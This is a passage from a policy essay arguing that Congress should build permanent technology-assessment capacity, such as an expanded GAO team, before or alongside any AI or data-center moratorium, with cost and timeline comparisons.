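Legislators can get answers from an existing office this week, whereas a pause doesn't by itself provide any. A new office would take much longer. The timeline in GAO (2019) shows that even an established agency took more than 16 years to get from its first trial assessments to a dedicated team. The team then grew from 49 people to a projected 175 in 2025, or about 21 a year. At that rate it would gain around 42 people during a two-year pause, which is probably more than the total staff that the new office Mark Takano and his colleagues want could afford.

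Permanent capacity is also far cheaper than a moratorium, though different people pay for it. In March 2026, Wilson (2026) asked House appropriators for $1 million for a permanent, nonpartisan office that would train members and staff to use new technology. If a moratorium delayed one $1 billion data center by a year, and its investors needed a 6 percent return, the delay would cost them about $60 million. That would fund a new technology office for ten years at the $6 million a year its supporters last requested. These numbers are illustrative, and a delay that kept a badly sited data center from being built could save its neighbors a lot of money. Still, the gap is so large that learning can hardly justify a broad halt unless the halt also prevents some harm.

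Critics on the right and the left make versions of this argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls a data-center moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that could derail innovation without resolving the disputes over electricity and water. The socialist magazine Jacobin, in *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and says the real challenge is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. Both doubt that stopping construction would produce new rules, though they want different ones.

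Cost is also the main reason politicians give for not having permanent capacity. A moratorium costs the government very little, so legislators can enact one without finding money for it, but a permanent office has to compete with other spending on Congress itself. Noveck reports that Congress's funding for itself has grown by only 8 percent over the last decade, and that 27 percent of it now goes to the Capitol Police and building renovation. Members also fear that voters will resent them for spending more on themselves.

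Knowledge lasts longer in an office such as GAO, whose analysts keep their jobs when a member loses an election. Members and aides take what they learn during a pause with them when they leave, and *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019, describes "stunning levels of turnover".

An office created during a moratorium may not last as long as the moratorium itself. The OTA was meant to be permanent but published reports for about 21 years, while the Internet tax moratorium was meant to last three years and is still in force after 28. An office needs a new appropriation every year, but a ban with no end date continues until a majority repeals it. A legislature that enacts both could therefore easily end up with only the moratorium.

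Legislators are also more likely to trust an existing office. By its own account, GAO had responded to every congressional request on science and technology as of February 2025. In 2024 it gave more than 90 technical consultations, and over the previous two years it had commented on 17 draft AI bills. It has also started assigning senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who don't lead a committee, the group that the OTA served least. GAO wrote this for the committees that decide its budget, so it had reason to stress its successes. But members wouldn't keep sending draft bills to an agency they distrusted. Having GAO do the study that a moratorium calls for might also reassure legislators who voted against the moratorium, since GAO's reputation doesn't depend on it.

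Companies that lose money under a moratorium will lobby to end it from the first day, and the public will notice if they succeed. An office can be cut more quietly, because a budget committee can reduce its funding in a single line that few voters hear about, as happened to the OTA.

### Using a pause and an office together

The formula also gives the shortest pause that would let legislators act on a study, S + P + D. With four months for drafting, that is seven months for a short report from an existing office, 16 for a full assessment on schedule, and 25 for the first report of a new office like the OTA. A legislature that already has an office could therefore learn what it needs in a pause of seven to 16 months, while one that has to create an office would need more than two years. Anyone worried about delay has a strong reason to fund the office before the pause begins.

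This suggests building capacity before enacting a pause. Congress could expand GAO's technology team in 2027, ask it for short reports on the most disputed technical questions, and decide whether to enact a pause once those reports arrived. Members might find they no longer needed a pause to learn. If they still wanted one for safety, they could make it shorter and aim it at the right systems.

The objection to building capacity before a pause is that companies would go on releasing stronger models in the meantime. Someone who thinks one of those models could help kill thousands of people would want the pause at once, before any analysts are hired. That person would want the study to begin the same day and would regard anything legislators learned as a bonus.

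Congress could do both without much extra cost. The law that creates the pause could name two or three technical questions, assign them to GAO, pay for the extra staff, and set one date for the reports and another for the vote. It could fund the staff for five years rather than one, so that they stay after the pause ends. New York's executive order already does part of this by giving state agencies narrow tasks with deadlines of 60 and 90 days.

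The pause might get all the political attention, and legislators might drop the money for analysts during the final negotiations because nobody was campaigning for it. The Senate and the House both studied AI in 2023 and 2024, but neither created a permanent office of its own afterward. Members who support a pause so that Congress can learn could protect the money by refusing to vote for a pause without it.
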